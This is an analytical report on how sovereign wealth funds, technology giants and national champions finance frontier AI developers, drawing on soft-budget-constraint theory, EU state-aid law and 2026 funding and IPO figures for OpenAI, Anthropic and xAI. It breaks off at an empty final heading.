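# Strategic capital in frontier AI: sovereign funds, technology giants and national champions

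## What does it mean for AI investment not to be bound by returns?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are organisations that train general-purpose AI models with capabilities at or close to the best available. Training such models costs billions of dollars, and a developer without a rich parent company usually has to raise much of that money from investors. Ordinary investors, such as venture capital firms and pension funds, invest because they expect a profit. Sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that states own), government agencies, and technology giants with other businesses to protect may have reasons beyond profit.

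Strategic capital is money from an investor who accepts a lower expected financial return in exchange for some other benefit, such as national capability, influence or the protection of another business. If enough of it goes into AI, companies that ordinary investors would have let fail may survive. But people use the phrase "not bound by returns" loosely. An investor who will wait fifteen years for a large profit is as bound by returns as one who wants it in two. Even money invested for some other benefit may not affect which companies survive.

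### What the money buys

A frontier developer pays mainly for chips, data centres and staff. It needs many thousands of specialised chips to train a model, and more to answer customers' requests. The data centres house, power and cool the chips. Developers rent much of this capacity from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. It relies on audited figures that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

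AI developers need outside money because of timing as much as losses. A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion training a model in its first year and earns $2 billion from it in the second. In that second year it must also train a successor, because rivals are training theirs and customers move to the best model. If the successor costs $4 billion, the developer is $2 billion short. If the successor then earns $8 billion in the third year and the next model costs $16 billion, the shortfall is $8 billion. Each finished model earned twice what it cost, but the shortfall still quadrupled. The gap closes only when training costs grow more slowly. If each model had cost only 50% more than the last, the developer could have funded training from its own revenue from the second year.

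Investors have so far covered the gap. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A developer that cannot raise the next round has to shrink or skip its next training run, and its models then fall behind. It usually ends up leaving the frontier by closing, selling, merging or moving to other products. Market discipline is the pressure investors and lenders exert by refusing further money when expected returns are too low.

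The pressure has eased for some developers. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as that of a profitable company, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand out of $141 billion raised. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the same filing, notes that revenue now exceeds the cost of computing. A company in this position could survive for some time after a failed funding round. But Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash, so it still depends on fast revenue growth or further investment.

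Headline losses are a poor guide to which developers are in danger, because they can include large non-cash charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives Anthropic a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025. Mowshowitz traces an $80 billion "loss" in the company's filing to the rising value of Anthropic's shares, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued but used no cash. OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $60.4 billion was also almost three times its operating loss of $20.92 billion.

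### The soft budget constraint

The standard account of organisations that escape market discipline comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who first set out the idea in 1976. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) describes how the strict link between an organisation's spending and its earnings loosens when another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. Help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. The more likely the organisation thinks such help is, the softer its budget constraint. Kornai drew his cases from Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, and found that firms with soft budget constraints respond less to prices and waste more. He also saw a milder form of the condition in mixed economies.

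Kornai later complained that readers had taken "soft budget constraint" to mean a bailout. In *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* (2009), he wrote that a bailout is an event, whereas a soft budget constraint is an expectation of rescue held by the person who decides how much to spend. That person may act on the expectation even if it is wrong. The expectation is a subjective probability between 0 and 1, and it can come from past rescues, a belief that one's activities are indispensable, or good contacts among those who control the money. Kornai repeated in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014) that a single rescue does not create the condition, which develops once organisations have built rescue into their plans.

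Kornai's data on Hungarian hospitals give the idea some support. He followed 42 that were in severe financial trouble in mid-2002. By the end of that year the authorities had given significant help to 36 of them. None closed or merged until 2007, when five did. The state had run a large rescue programme in 1996 and ran a second in 2002. Of the 30 hospitals helped in the second, 16 had already received help in the first.

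Kornai allowed four outcomes for an organisation in trouble: it stays in trouble, recovers by its own efforts, is rescued, or exits. *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory* (1998) describes the whole subject as a theory of exit. His scheme needs adjusting for AI because it counts a change of profile among the ways to recover. A developer that gave up frontier training and survived by selling applications would count as a recovery, even though the frontier had lost a competitor.

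A large investment from a government or a technology giant is therefore weak evidence of a soft budget constraint. Better evidence would be a developer taking on obligations beyond its likely income because its managers expect someone to cover them. Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments could reflect confidence in future sales or some expectation of help, and an outsider cannot tell which from the amount alone.

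### Why a funder pays a second time

Kornai explained soft budget constraints mostly by politics and paternalism. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that they can also arise when the funder seeks only profit. In its model, a funder cannot tell good projects from poor ones in advance. A good project finishes after one round of funding, while a poor one needs two rounds and returns less than their total cost.

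In an example with invented figures, each round costs $10 billion and the slow project will be worth $15 billion when complete. Nobody who knew this at the start would pay $20 billion for the two rounds, but the funder finds out only after spending the first $10 billion. Stopping then would mean losing $10 billion, while paying another $10 billion and collecting $15 billion would mean losing $5 billion overall, so the funder pays. The founder can foresee this, so she asks for money that she would not have sought if she had expected the funder to stop.

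Spreading the money among several funders can restore discipline. Suppose the first funder has only $10 billion and must bring in a second funder for the next round. The first funder's supervision makes the project more valuable, but the second cannot observe how carefully the first has supervised and demands a share of the proceeds. With less to gain, the first funder supervises less. If the project's value drops from $15 billion to $8 billion as a result, nobody will pay $10 billion to finish it. Founders of slow projects learn that they will not get a second round, so they do not seek funding.

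The same refusal also prevents good projects that are slow. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third type of project, which needs two rounds and is very profitable, but looks the same as a poor project at the halfway point. With small funders, capable founders expect a refusal and choose quick, modest projects instead. This can happen even when nearly all founders are capable. With large funders, the slow, profitable projects go ahead, along with some poor ones, and everyone can be better off if the slow projects are profitable enough. In this model, a funder is "large" if it has spare money for a second round, whatever its total assets.

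A frontier developer that has not yet repaid its investors is in this ambiguous position, halfway through its project. If it could not raise money from scattered investors, that would not prove that it deserved to fail. A second or third investment from an existing backer would not prove a strategic motive either, because the backer may be trying to limit its loss on money already invested. A funder that counts benefits to the recipient as well as its own profit will refinance even more readily, as Dewatripont and Maskin point out. The person deciding may also have a career reason to keep funding the company. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that officials in charge of failing state firms keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, since selling the firm would mean admitting the loss.

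### Patience, risk and lower returns

Patience means waiting longer for the same yearly return. An investor who requires 10% a year on $10 billion wants about $16 billion after five years or about $26 billion after ten. A patient investor will wait the ten years but still wants the $26 billion. A Gulf fund that invests for the decades after oil may be patient in this sense without accepting a lower return.

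Appetite for risk is an investor's willingness to accept a wide spread of possible outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of $120 billion is worth $12 billion on average, but nine times out of ten the investor loses the whole stake. A small fund might sensibly refuse to pay $10 billion for that chance. A very large fund that holds many such bets can accept it and expect a profit.

An investor accepts a lower return only if it would knowingly pay more than an asset is worth. If it pays $10 billion for something worth $8 billion, it needs a reason other than financial return, and $2 billion of the payment is a subsidy.

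Patience and subsidy can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the distinction depends on the yearly return one thinks the investor should require. A project that will pay $20 billion in ten years is worth $12.3 billion today to an investor who requires 5% a year and $7.7 billion to one who requires 10%, so only the first would buy it for $10 billion. That purchase is patient if the investor could earn at most 5% elsewhere at similar risk, but it is a subsidy if other investments of similar risk pay 10%, even if the investor describes it as long-term.

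### The continuation rule

These pieces fit into a single rule for the moment when a developer asks for its next round. An investor should pay if

expected financial value + strategic benefit + expected rescue value ≥ cost of the round.

All amounts are in today's money. Strategic benefit is the value the investor places on whatever it gets besides the financial return. Expected rescue value is the amount the investor thinks it would recover from a third party, such as a government, if the developer failed, multiplied by the probability of that recovery. Money already spent is excluded.

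Suppose a funding round costs $10 billion and offers a 10% chance of $80 billion and otherwise nothing. Its expected financial value is $8 billion, so an investor who wants only a financial return would not invest. The table shows this case and three variations.

| Case | Financial value | Strategic benefit | Rescue value | Total | Decision at a cost of $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | $8bn | 0 | 0 | $8bn | Stop |
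| Investor values national capability at $3bn | $8bn | $3bn | 0 | $11bn | Pay |
| 90% chance of recovering $3bn through a rescue | $8bn | 0 | $2.7bn | $10.7bn | Pay |
| Investor puts the chance of success at 13% | $10.4bn | 0 | 0 | $10.4bn | Pay |

The rescue case assumes that a rescuer steps in every time the developer fails, which is 90% of the time. If rescue is less certain, the investment may no longer be worthwhile. For a rescue that pays $3 billion, the investor needs to believe that it would follow at least about 74% of failures. The investor's decision therefore depends on the same kind of subjective probability that is central to Kornai's theory, although he was mainly concerned with the organisation that spends the money. When both developer and investor expect a rescue, the developer spends more freely and the investor is more willing to fund that spending.

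In the last row of the table, an investor pays for purely financial reasons because it puts the chance of success at about 13%, where others put it at 10%. Raising the estimate by two and a half percentage points has the same effect as adding $2 billion of strategic benefit, and nobody can estimate a frontier developer's chance of success that precisely. An outsider who sees an investor pay more than others therefore cannot conclude that its motives are strategic, since it may just be more optimistic. Deal terms and the investor's own documents are better evidence of its motives than the payment itself.

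### How European law draws the line

European Union officials have had to distinguish commercial from strategic investment for decades, because EU law restricts the help that member states may give particular companies. *Notion of State aid*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists four conditions that must all hold before a measure counts as state aid: the support comes from the state or its resources, it gives certain companies an advantage, it distorts or could distort competition, and it affects trade between member states. Whether there is an advantage depends on whether the company got terms that differ from normal market conditions.

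When a government invests, officials and judges decide this with the market economy operator test. They ask whether a private investor of comparable size would have made the same investment in normal market conditions. Social, regional and industrial policy goals do not count. Cheap funding does not excuse a poor investment either. Lexxion's legal commentary, *Commission Notice on the Notion of State Aid*, explains that a rational investor would seek the most profit however little it cost to raise the money. The test removes strategic benefit from the left-hand side of the continuation rule and checks whether the rest covers the cost. It also largely removes rescue value, because EU law generally treats unlimited state guarantees, including implicit ones, as outside market terms.

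The authorities judge the investment on what the government knew when it decided, so a later profit does not justify a decision that nobody could have defended at the time. Where there is doubt, the government has to produce the kind of analysis a private investor would have made beforehand, such as a business plan.

The most direct evidence that a state is investing on market terms is a private investor who joins the same deal at the same time and on the same terms, with a stake large enough to matter. When the city of Amsterdam invested in a broadband company, two private operators took a third of the equity, enough to block strategic decisions, and the European Commission accepted this as significant. When the Agricultural Bank of Greece raised capital, private investors supplied 10% and the state 90%, and the Commission refused to treat the two as equal partners. If there is no suitable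 private partner, officials compare the deal with similar private ones, or estimate its return and compare that with the return investors would require for the same level of risk.

The law also addresses the problem that Dewatripont and Maskin described. A government that already owns part of a struggling company may compare the new payment with what it would lose in a liquidation, as a private owner would. In a 2013 case about the Austrian state of Burgenland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an earlier exposure does not count if no profit-seeking investor would have taken it on. Otherwise a government could make one bad investment and justify every later one by the need to protect it.

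The test would be hard to apply to frontier AI because suitable evidence may be lacking. Officials recognise that some public investments are so large or unusual that no private investor could match them, and that prices are useless for comparison where public money has distorted them. Both problems could arise in funding rounds worth tens of billions of dollars in which several investors have strategic reasons to take part. A private co-investor might also have joined only because the state's presence made a rescue more likely. The test covers only the public resources of member states, so it doesn't apply to a technology giant investing its own money. But its central question, whether a profit-seeking investor would have invested on the same terms, is still the right one to ask about any investor. Answering it for a hyperscaler takes particular care, because money invested in a developer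 may return as payments for computing, and profit earned in another division still counts as a return.

### Decisive money

An investor can fail the market test without changing the number of competitors at the frontier. Suppose a sovereign fund puts $5 billion into an oversubscribed round and would have accepted half the usual return. Its motives are strategic, but if it had not invested, other investors would have taken its place, perhaps at a slightly lower share price, and the developer would still have survived. Funding changes the number of competitors only if it is decisive, meaning that the developer would have left the frontier without it because no other investor would have provided the money on workable terms.

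Strategic money would be decisive in the round that costs $10 billion but is worth $8 billion. Ordinary investors alone would not fund it at any share price, because the price only determines how the parties divide the $8 billion, and even the whole company is worth less than the $10 billion invested. Yet the strategic investor does not have to fund the whole round. It could pay $4 billion for a stake worth $2 billion, while ordinary investors pay $6 billion for stakes worth $6 billion. A strategic benefit of $3 billion would more than cover the first investor's $2 billion loss, and the others would earn a normal return. Investors who care only about profit would then provide 60% of the money, but they would not invest without the strategic investor's $2 billion subsidy.

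The terms on which strategic investors join a round are a better guide to whether it depended on them than the share they supply. A fund that supplies 80% of a round may be replaceable if others wanted to join, while a round may depend on a fund that supplies a small part on generous terms. If everyone in the $10 billion round had paid the same price, the ordinary investors would have received 80 cents of value for each dollar, so they would not have invested. This is why European officials look so closely for private investors on equal terms.

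The size of an investment can also be a poor guide to how much the developer needed it. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic holds only about $10 billion less than it has ever raised. If so, the money most likely to have been decisive for its survival came early, when it had little revenue and few alternatives, in rounds far smaller than those of 2026. The later money may serve a different purpose, such as persuading suppliers that Anthropic can honour its commitments. Whether an investor kept a developer competitive depends on who else was willing to invest when the developer needed the money.

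## Why do Gulf sovereign funds invest in frontier AI labs?

Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia hold shares in frontier developers through funds and companies that their governments own or back. These governments want to rely less on oil, and some are building large data centres that need American chips, so they have plausible reasons to accept a lower return on AI shares. Whether they have done so depends mainly on the price they paid and which other investors were willing to pay the same.

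### The investors and their stakes

Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, which the AI conglomerate G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and later merged into SpaceX. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) backs Humain, an AI company that has invested in xAI.

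The table lists the main purchases. Companies label their private funding rounds with successive letters. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

| Developer | Round | Gulf investors | Total raised | Gulf contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | MGX | $6.6bn | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | 2025, at a $300bn valuation | MGX | $40bn | Not disclosed |
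| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX (co-lead) | $122bn | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | 2024, existing shares | Mubadala | Nothing for Anthropic | About $500m |
| Anthropic | Series F, 2025 | QIA | $13bn | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Series G, February 2026 | MGX (co-lead) | $30bn | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | MGX | $65bn | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | IPO, November 2026 | MGX | $81.3bn | Not disclosed |
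| xAI | Series C, December 2024 | QIA, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | $6bn | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Series E, early 2026 | Humain, MGX | $20bn | Humain: $3bn |

Humain invested $3 billion (Hancock, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, 2026) in xAI's Series E, or 15% of the round. The total Gulf share was higher because MGX also invested. The Gulf share of other rounds is hard to determine. MGX co-led OpenAI's March 2026 round and Anthropic's Series G (Ya Libnan, *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026), but a co-leader may supply only a small part of the money. Two days before Anthropic announced Series G, Bloomberg reported that MGX would probably contribute hundreds of millions of dollars (*MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise*, 2026). A contribution under $1 billion would have been at most about 3% of the round.

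MGX's total holding in Anthropic must be much larger than that figure suggests. After Anthropic's first day of trading, on 19 November, an MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealised gain at about $20 billion (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). A $1 billion investment at the Series G valuation of $380 billion would have gained that much only if Anthropic were worth about $8 trillion, eight times its valuation in May. MGX therefore either invested far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected or bought a lot at other times. Varghese reports that it already held a stake before Series G and bought more in the IPO.

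*Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 界面, reports that the Abu Dhabi AI investor MGX has a paper gain of $20 billion from Anthropic's IPO, which means its stake is worth more than $20 billion. The article places MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding strategic shareholders and founders. By comparison, Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* (2026) puts the stake of Coatue, a large American technology investor, at $10.5 billion just before the IPO.

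MGX's plans put a rough limit on its share of recent rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in their three private rounds of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that MGX would need to invest up to $10 billion a year to reach its long-term goal of more than $100 billion in assets. A year of investment at that rate would have covered less than 5% of the three rounds. MGX could have invested faster, but even the entire $49 billion fund it closed in mid-2026 would have covered only 23%, and it spread that fund over at least 14 companies.

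### The strategic explanation

Abu Dhabi presented MGX as a national project from the start. TRENDS MENA's *Abu Dhabi launches technology investment company MGX* quotes Sheikh Tahnoon calling it a "UAE national champion" and saying that Abu Dhabi's global AI investment strategy would guide it. The emirate's council on AI and advanced technology, which he chairs, created the company. His security post is weaker evidence of a strategic motive than it may seem, because he also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which holds a conventional portfolio of shares, bonds and property.

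The Gulf governments probably need advanced chips more than anything else from the United States, which controls their export. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a partnership. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it covers the security of AI models, chips and data and is meant to ease investment between the countries. Its flagship project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on a campus in Abu Dhabi that may grow to five gigawatts. Hancock puts the cost at around $30 billion and reports that the first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026.

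It is less clear that owning shares in AI developers helps with any of this. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE had agreed to fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. MGX helps to meet that commitment by paying for data centres directly. With partners, it has bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. Data Center Observer's *MGX*, an unofficial dataset, also lists a $7 billion investment in the first $100 billion of OpenAI's American Stargate project. OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus too, so a stake in OpenAI might help to secure that relationship. Anthropic isn't among the campus partners Hancock lists, so the strategic explanation fits MGX's Anthropic stake less well.

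Among Gulf investors, Humain has the clearest strategic reason to fund an AI lab, because it builds data centres in Saudi Arabia and needs customers for them. In November 2025, shortly before Humain invested in xAI, the two companies announced plans for a Saudi data centre of at least 500 megawatts. An investor with that kind of contract could accept a poor return on its shares and still gain overall, because the lab would pay to rent its computing capacity. But some of that gain would be ordinary profit earned in another part of the business. Humain's shares in xAI have since become shares in SpaceX, a much broader company.

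Economic diversification is a weaker reason to accept a low return. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and that the UAE wants 40% by 2031. Shares in a San Francisco company add little to either figure. They give the state an income that doesn't depend on oil, but so would any profitable foreign investment. A government that wants to replace oil income also has good reason to seek the highest return it can get.

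The last possible motive is goodwill in Washington. About 70% of MGX's capital goes to North America, according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*. *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026), published by UAE Preferred, a site that promotes UAE-US economic ties, gives a target of up to 80% and presents the Anthropic deal as support for American innovation. The UAE government clearly values being seen as a friendly investor. However, most of the leading developers outside China are American, so a fund seeking only profit from frontier AI would also have put most of its money in the United States.

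MGX's decision to back three rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, is similarly ambiguous. A government unsure which developer will win might want good relations with all of them, and an ordinary investor might buy all three to spread its risk. In either case, MGX has less reason to rescue any one of them than an investor with a stake in that company alone. If xAI stopped competing at the frontier, some of its customers would move to OpenAI and Anthropic, and MGX would recover part of its loss through its shares in those two companies.

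### The financial explanation

MGX's gain on Anthropic does not show why it invested, because an investor with strategic motives can also be lucky. Losses don't reveal motives either, since even investors who care only about profit can lose heavily. SoftBank's first Vision Fund, into which PIF and Mubadala put large sums in 2017, made a disastrous investment in the office-rental company WeWork. What a profit-seeking investor did with the same opportunity at the time is better evidence, as in the European market test.

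Many investors seeking financial returns also bought stakes in Anthropic. The National (2026) lists GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, among the leaders of Series G, along with Coatue, D.E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and ICONIQ. Most of these are private American firms that invest for profit. GIC lists MGX as a participant in Series H, but not a leader. Capital Group and Coatue were among the six leaders, and other large investors included Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Baillie Gifford and Blackstone. Amazon and other hyperscalers supplied $15 billion of the round's $65 billion under earlier commitments.

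Investors in the same private round normally buy the same class of shares at the same price. If MGX did so here, it paid no more than the shares were worth to asset managers who answer to pensioners and savers, so it paid nothing extra for any strategic benefit. This reasoning would fail if MGX had a side agreement giving it worse financial terms in exchange for something else, or if the private investors had joined only because they expected Gulf money to cover a later shortfall. There is no public evidence of such an agreement. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with demand in the IPO, for which Gulf News reported orders for close to seven times the shares on offer.

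MGX also invests money from outside investors. In July 2026 it announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion. The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* lists regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions as the sources. MGX probably planned from its first months to raise outside money, since *MGX Fund ILP*, in the register of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM, dates the fund's establishment to May 2024. In a statement quoted by Reddy, MGX promised its investors "highly curated exposure" to AI. The fund's holdings include OpenAI and SpaceX, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*.

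If MGX overpaid for OpenAI shares to please the US government, a pension fund in Canada or Japan that had invested with MGX would bear part of the cost and gain nothing from better relations between Abu Dhabi and Washington. MGX would then find its next fund harder to raise. The pressure not to overpay depends on how much of the $49 billion came from such investors, which MGX has not disclosed. The regional sovereign funds may share Abu Dhabi's aims, and MGX can also buy shares outside the fund.

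At its October 2026 meeting, MGX's board discussed using some existing holdings to give investors cash early, according to the state news agency's account in Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). The directors also reviewed revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson later defended MGX's repeated purchases of Anthropic shares as a conventional fund manager would, by saying they had kept the firm's average entry valuation attractive.

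Strategy may still have affected how much MGX bought. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) recounts that Abu Dhabi decided in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, that it needed a separate company for AI investment. A government that cared only about returns might have let its existing funds decide how much to invest in AI, and they could have chosen to invest less. MGX could have paid a fair price for each share and still bought too many. But a large AI portfolio may suit a state whose main income comes from oil, because AI shares and oil are unlikely to fall in value together every time.

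### What the Santiago Principles ask for

In 2008, a group of states with sovereign wealth funds agreed on the Santiago Principles, a set of 24 voluntary rules for such funds. Under Principle 19, each fund should seek the highest financial return for the risk it takes, in line with its investment policy. If considerations other than economic and financial ones affect its decisions, the fund should set them out in that policy and make them public. Mubadala and QIA both belong to the international forum that maintains the principles.

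By this standard, MGX's public statements are incomplete. They give national reasons for the company's existence and financial ones for its purchases. For example, the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's 2nd board meeting of 2025* (2025) attributed a further investment in OpenAI to confidence in its products and revenue growth. Neither that statement nor the one at MGX's launch indicates how much return MGX would sacrifice for a national aim. MGX has something to disclose under Principle 19 only if it would sacrifice some return. In that case, its investment policy should say so, and the outside investors in its fund would have good reason to ask.

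The word "economic" is also broad. A government could argue that winning a data centre for Abu Dhabi is an economic consideration even if it costs the fund money. The principles therefore separate commercial from strategic investment less sharply than the European test, which excludes industrial policy goals. If a fund that follows the principles discloses no other motives, that is only weak evidence that it invests for profit.

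### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic at first turned down Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor. In practice, the refusal did not exclude every Gulf fund. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares in early 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, but Mubadala bought about $500 million worth. That money went to FTX's creditors and did not fund Anthropic's research.

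Anthropic changed course on Gulf money in 2025 because it wanted more capital. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in a memo to staff, published by WIRED that July, that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to it. He acknowledged that authoritarian governments would profit from the company's success and said he was unhappy about it. He still opposed building large AI training clusters in the region because he thought controlling the hardware would give those governments far more power than owning shares. QIA joined the $13 billion Series F later that year, and EnterpriseAM describes it as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer until MGX co-led Series G.

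Amodei wanted the investors to have a purely financial stake, and Anthropic's share structure gives them little formal power. After the IPO, a special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement. An investor with 2% of the remaining votes would have about 1% of the total. A separate trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the directors. Some shareholders, mainly strategic business partners, hold shares with no vote on most matters. It is not publicly known whether MGX or QIA negotiated access to private information before the IPO.

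The prospect of further investment may give a fund more influence than its formal rights do. Amodei warned in his memo that a fund that might invest billions more could press for concessions, such as a data centre in the Gulf, even without voting rights. He proposed refusing such demands and seeing how much Anthropic could raise anyway. Anthropic is now better placed to refuse because it has large cash reserves and can sell shares to the public. MGX welcomed Series H partly for its support of safety research, but that does not show that MGX made safety a condition of its investment.

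### What could cut off the money

Gulf funds depend heavily on oil and gas income, and their governments can draw on them when that income falls or other needs grow. In May 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which published 卜's report on the MGX fund, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, ran a headline about an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that was short of money and had sold billions of dollars' worth of American shares. In June the site carried a report that the UAE would release about $10 billion to Iran in return for a promise to stop attacks.

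Neither problem seems to have reduced investment in AI much so far. MGX joined Anthropic's Series H in the same month as the reported share sale, closed its fund above target a few weeks later and bought more Anthropic shares in November. Fortune, Hancock's magazine, reported in June that the Iran conflict had not reduced the Gulf's interest in investing abroad, despite American and European fears that it would. MGX's outside investors may also protect it from a fall in oil income, because investors in such funds usually commit their money years in advance.

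Domestic projects are a more lasting competitor for the same money. The $30 billion for the Abu Dhabi campus is more than half the size of MGX's fund, although several partners are developing the campus. PIF has to pay for Saudi Arabia's huge construction programme as well as Humain. If money became scarce, a government with a strategic motive might well choose a domestic data centre over foreign shares, because the data centre brings jobs and gives the government computing capacity it controls.

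The US government can also block or restrict a purchase. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals that give a foreign investor control of an American company. Since a 2018 law, it can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical information that isn't public. A Gulf fund can largely avoid review of a small stake by asking for none of these rights. The rules therefore encourage Gulf funds to take the passive, purely financial stake that Amodei said he wanted. A fund that does so gives up the most direct ways of using its shares to build national capability.

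## How far do technology giants' cash flows shield AI labs from investors?

Alphabet, Google's parent, funds its AI lab with money from Search, YouTube and cloud computing, and the lab does not sell shares to Gulf funds or anyone else. Meta funds its lab mainly from advertising. Amazon and Microsoft train some models themselves, but they are better known in AI for their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab with this kind of parent or backer can survive results that would put a start-up out of business, as long as the larger company has the cash and its shareholders cannot or will not stop it from spending it.

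### Spare cash and founder control

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), by the economist Michael Jensen, gives the classic reason to distrust investments by cash-rich companies. A manager who needs outside money for a project must convince investors that it will be profitable. A manager whose company has spare cash can skip that step, and may want to, because running a larger company brings more power and usually more pay. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. High oil prices in the 1970s left the companies with spare cash, and managers kept exploring even when the expected return was below what shareholders could have earned elsewhere. Mobil also bought a chain of department stores. An oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more exploration.

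Companies report free cash flow as the cash from operations minus capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Jensen instead used the term for the cash left over after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion a year, it has $60 billion of worthwhile projects, and its managers spend the other $40 billion on data centres for an AI lab, which will never earn back their cost. The company reports free cash flow of zero, but in Jensen's sense it has $40 billion. A company that reports no free cash flow may therefore have had a lot of cash that its managers were free to spend, and did.

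Jensen thought debt could limit the waste, because a company has to pay its lenders before it can spend on anything else. A hostile takeover could also remove wasteful managers, but nobody can take over a company against the wishes of a founder who controls most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60.6% of the votes at Meta with only 13.4% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). He can choose the whole board by himself. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also held slightly more than half of their company's votes in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft have no shares with extra votes, so their outside shareholders could in principle replace the board.

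Meta's virtual reality business, Reality Labs, is a good test of how much founder control matters. It has lost tens of billions of dollars since 2020, and many shareholders objected. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day, partly because of this spending, and Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people two weeks later. But he kept funding Reality Labs, and Meta didn't announce until October 2026 that it would move some of the money to AI. The episode suggests that investors can make a controlling founder economise but have little say over which project he cuts.

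### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI used to raise its own funding rounds. Since Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, investors can no longer judge it separately. Anyone who wants shares in the satellite business has to buy a share of the AI business too. Investors who think the AI spending is wasteful can still refuse to buy SpaceX shares or offer less for them, but they cannot refuse money to xAI alone.

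SpaceX's AI segment had $16.44 billion in capital expenditure and $7.56 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That quarter's capital expenditure would have used up more than 80% of the $20 billion raised in xAI's last private round, to which Saudi Arabia's Humain contributed. Even if the segment had had no running costs, its revenue would have fallen $8.9 billion short of its capital expenditure.

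SpaceX probably protects xAI more through its access to investors than through spare cash. It made its first operating profit as a public company only in that quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Its AI revenue passed that of Starlink, its satellite internet service, helped by computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX is thus partly paying for its AI hardware by renting it to xAI's competitors. This income could help xAI keep competing by covering some of its costs. But if renting out chips proves much more profitable than training models on them, SpaceX will have a reason to train less.

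### Capital spending overtakes cash flow

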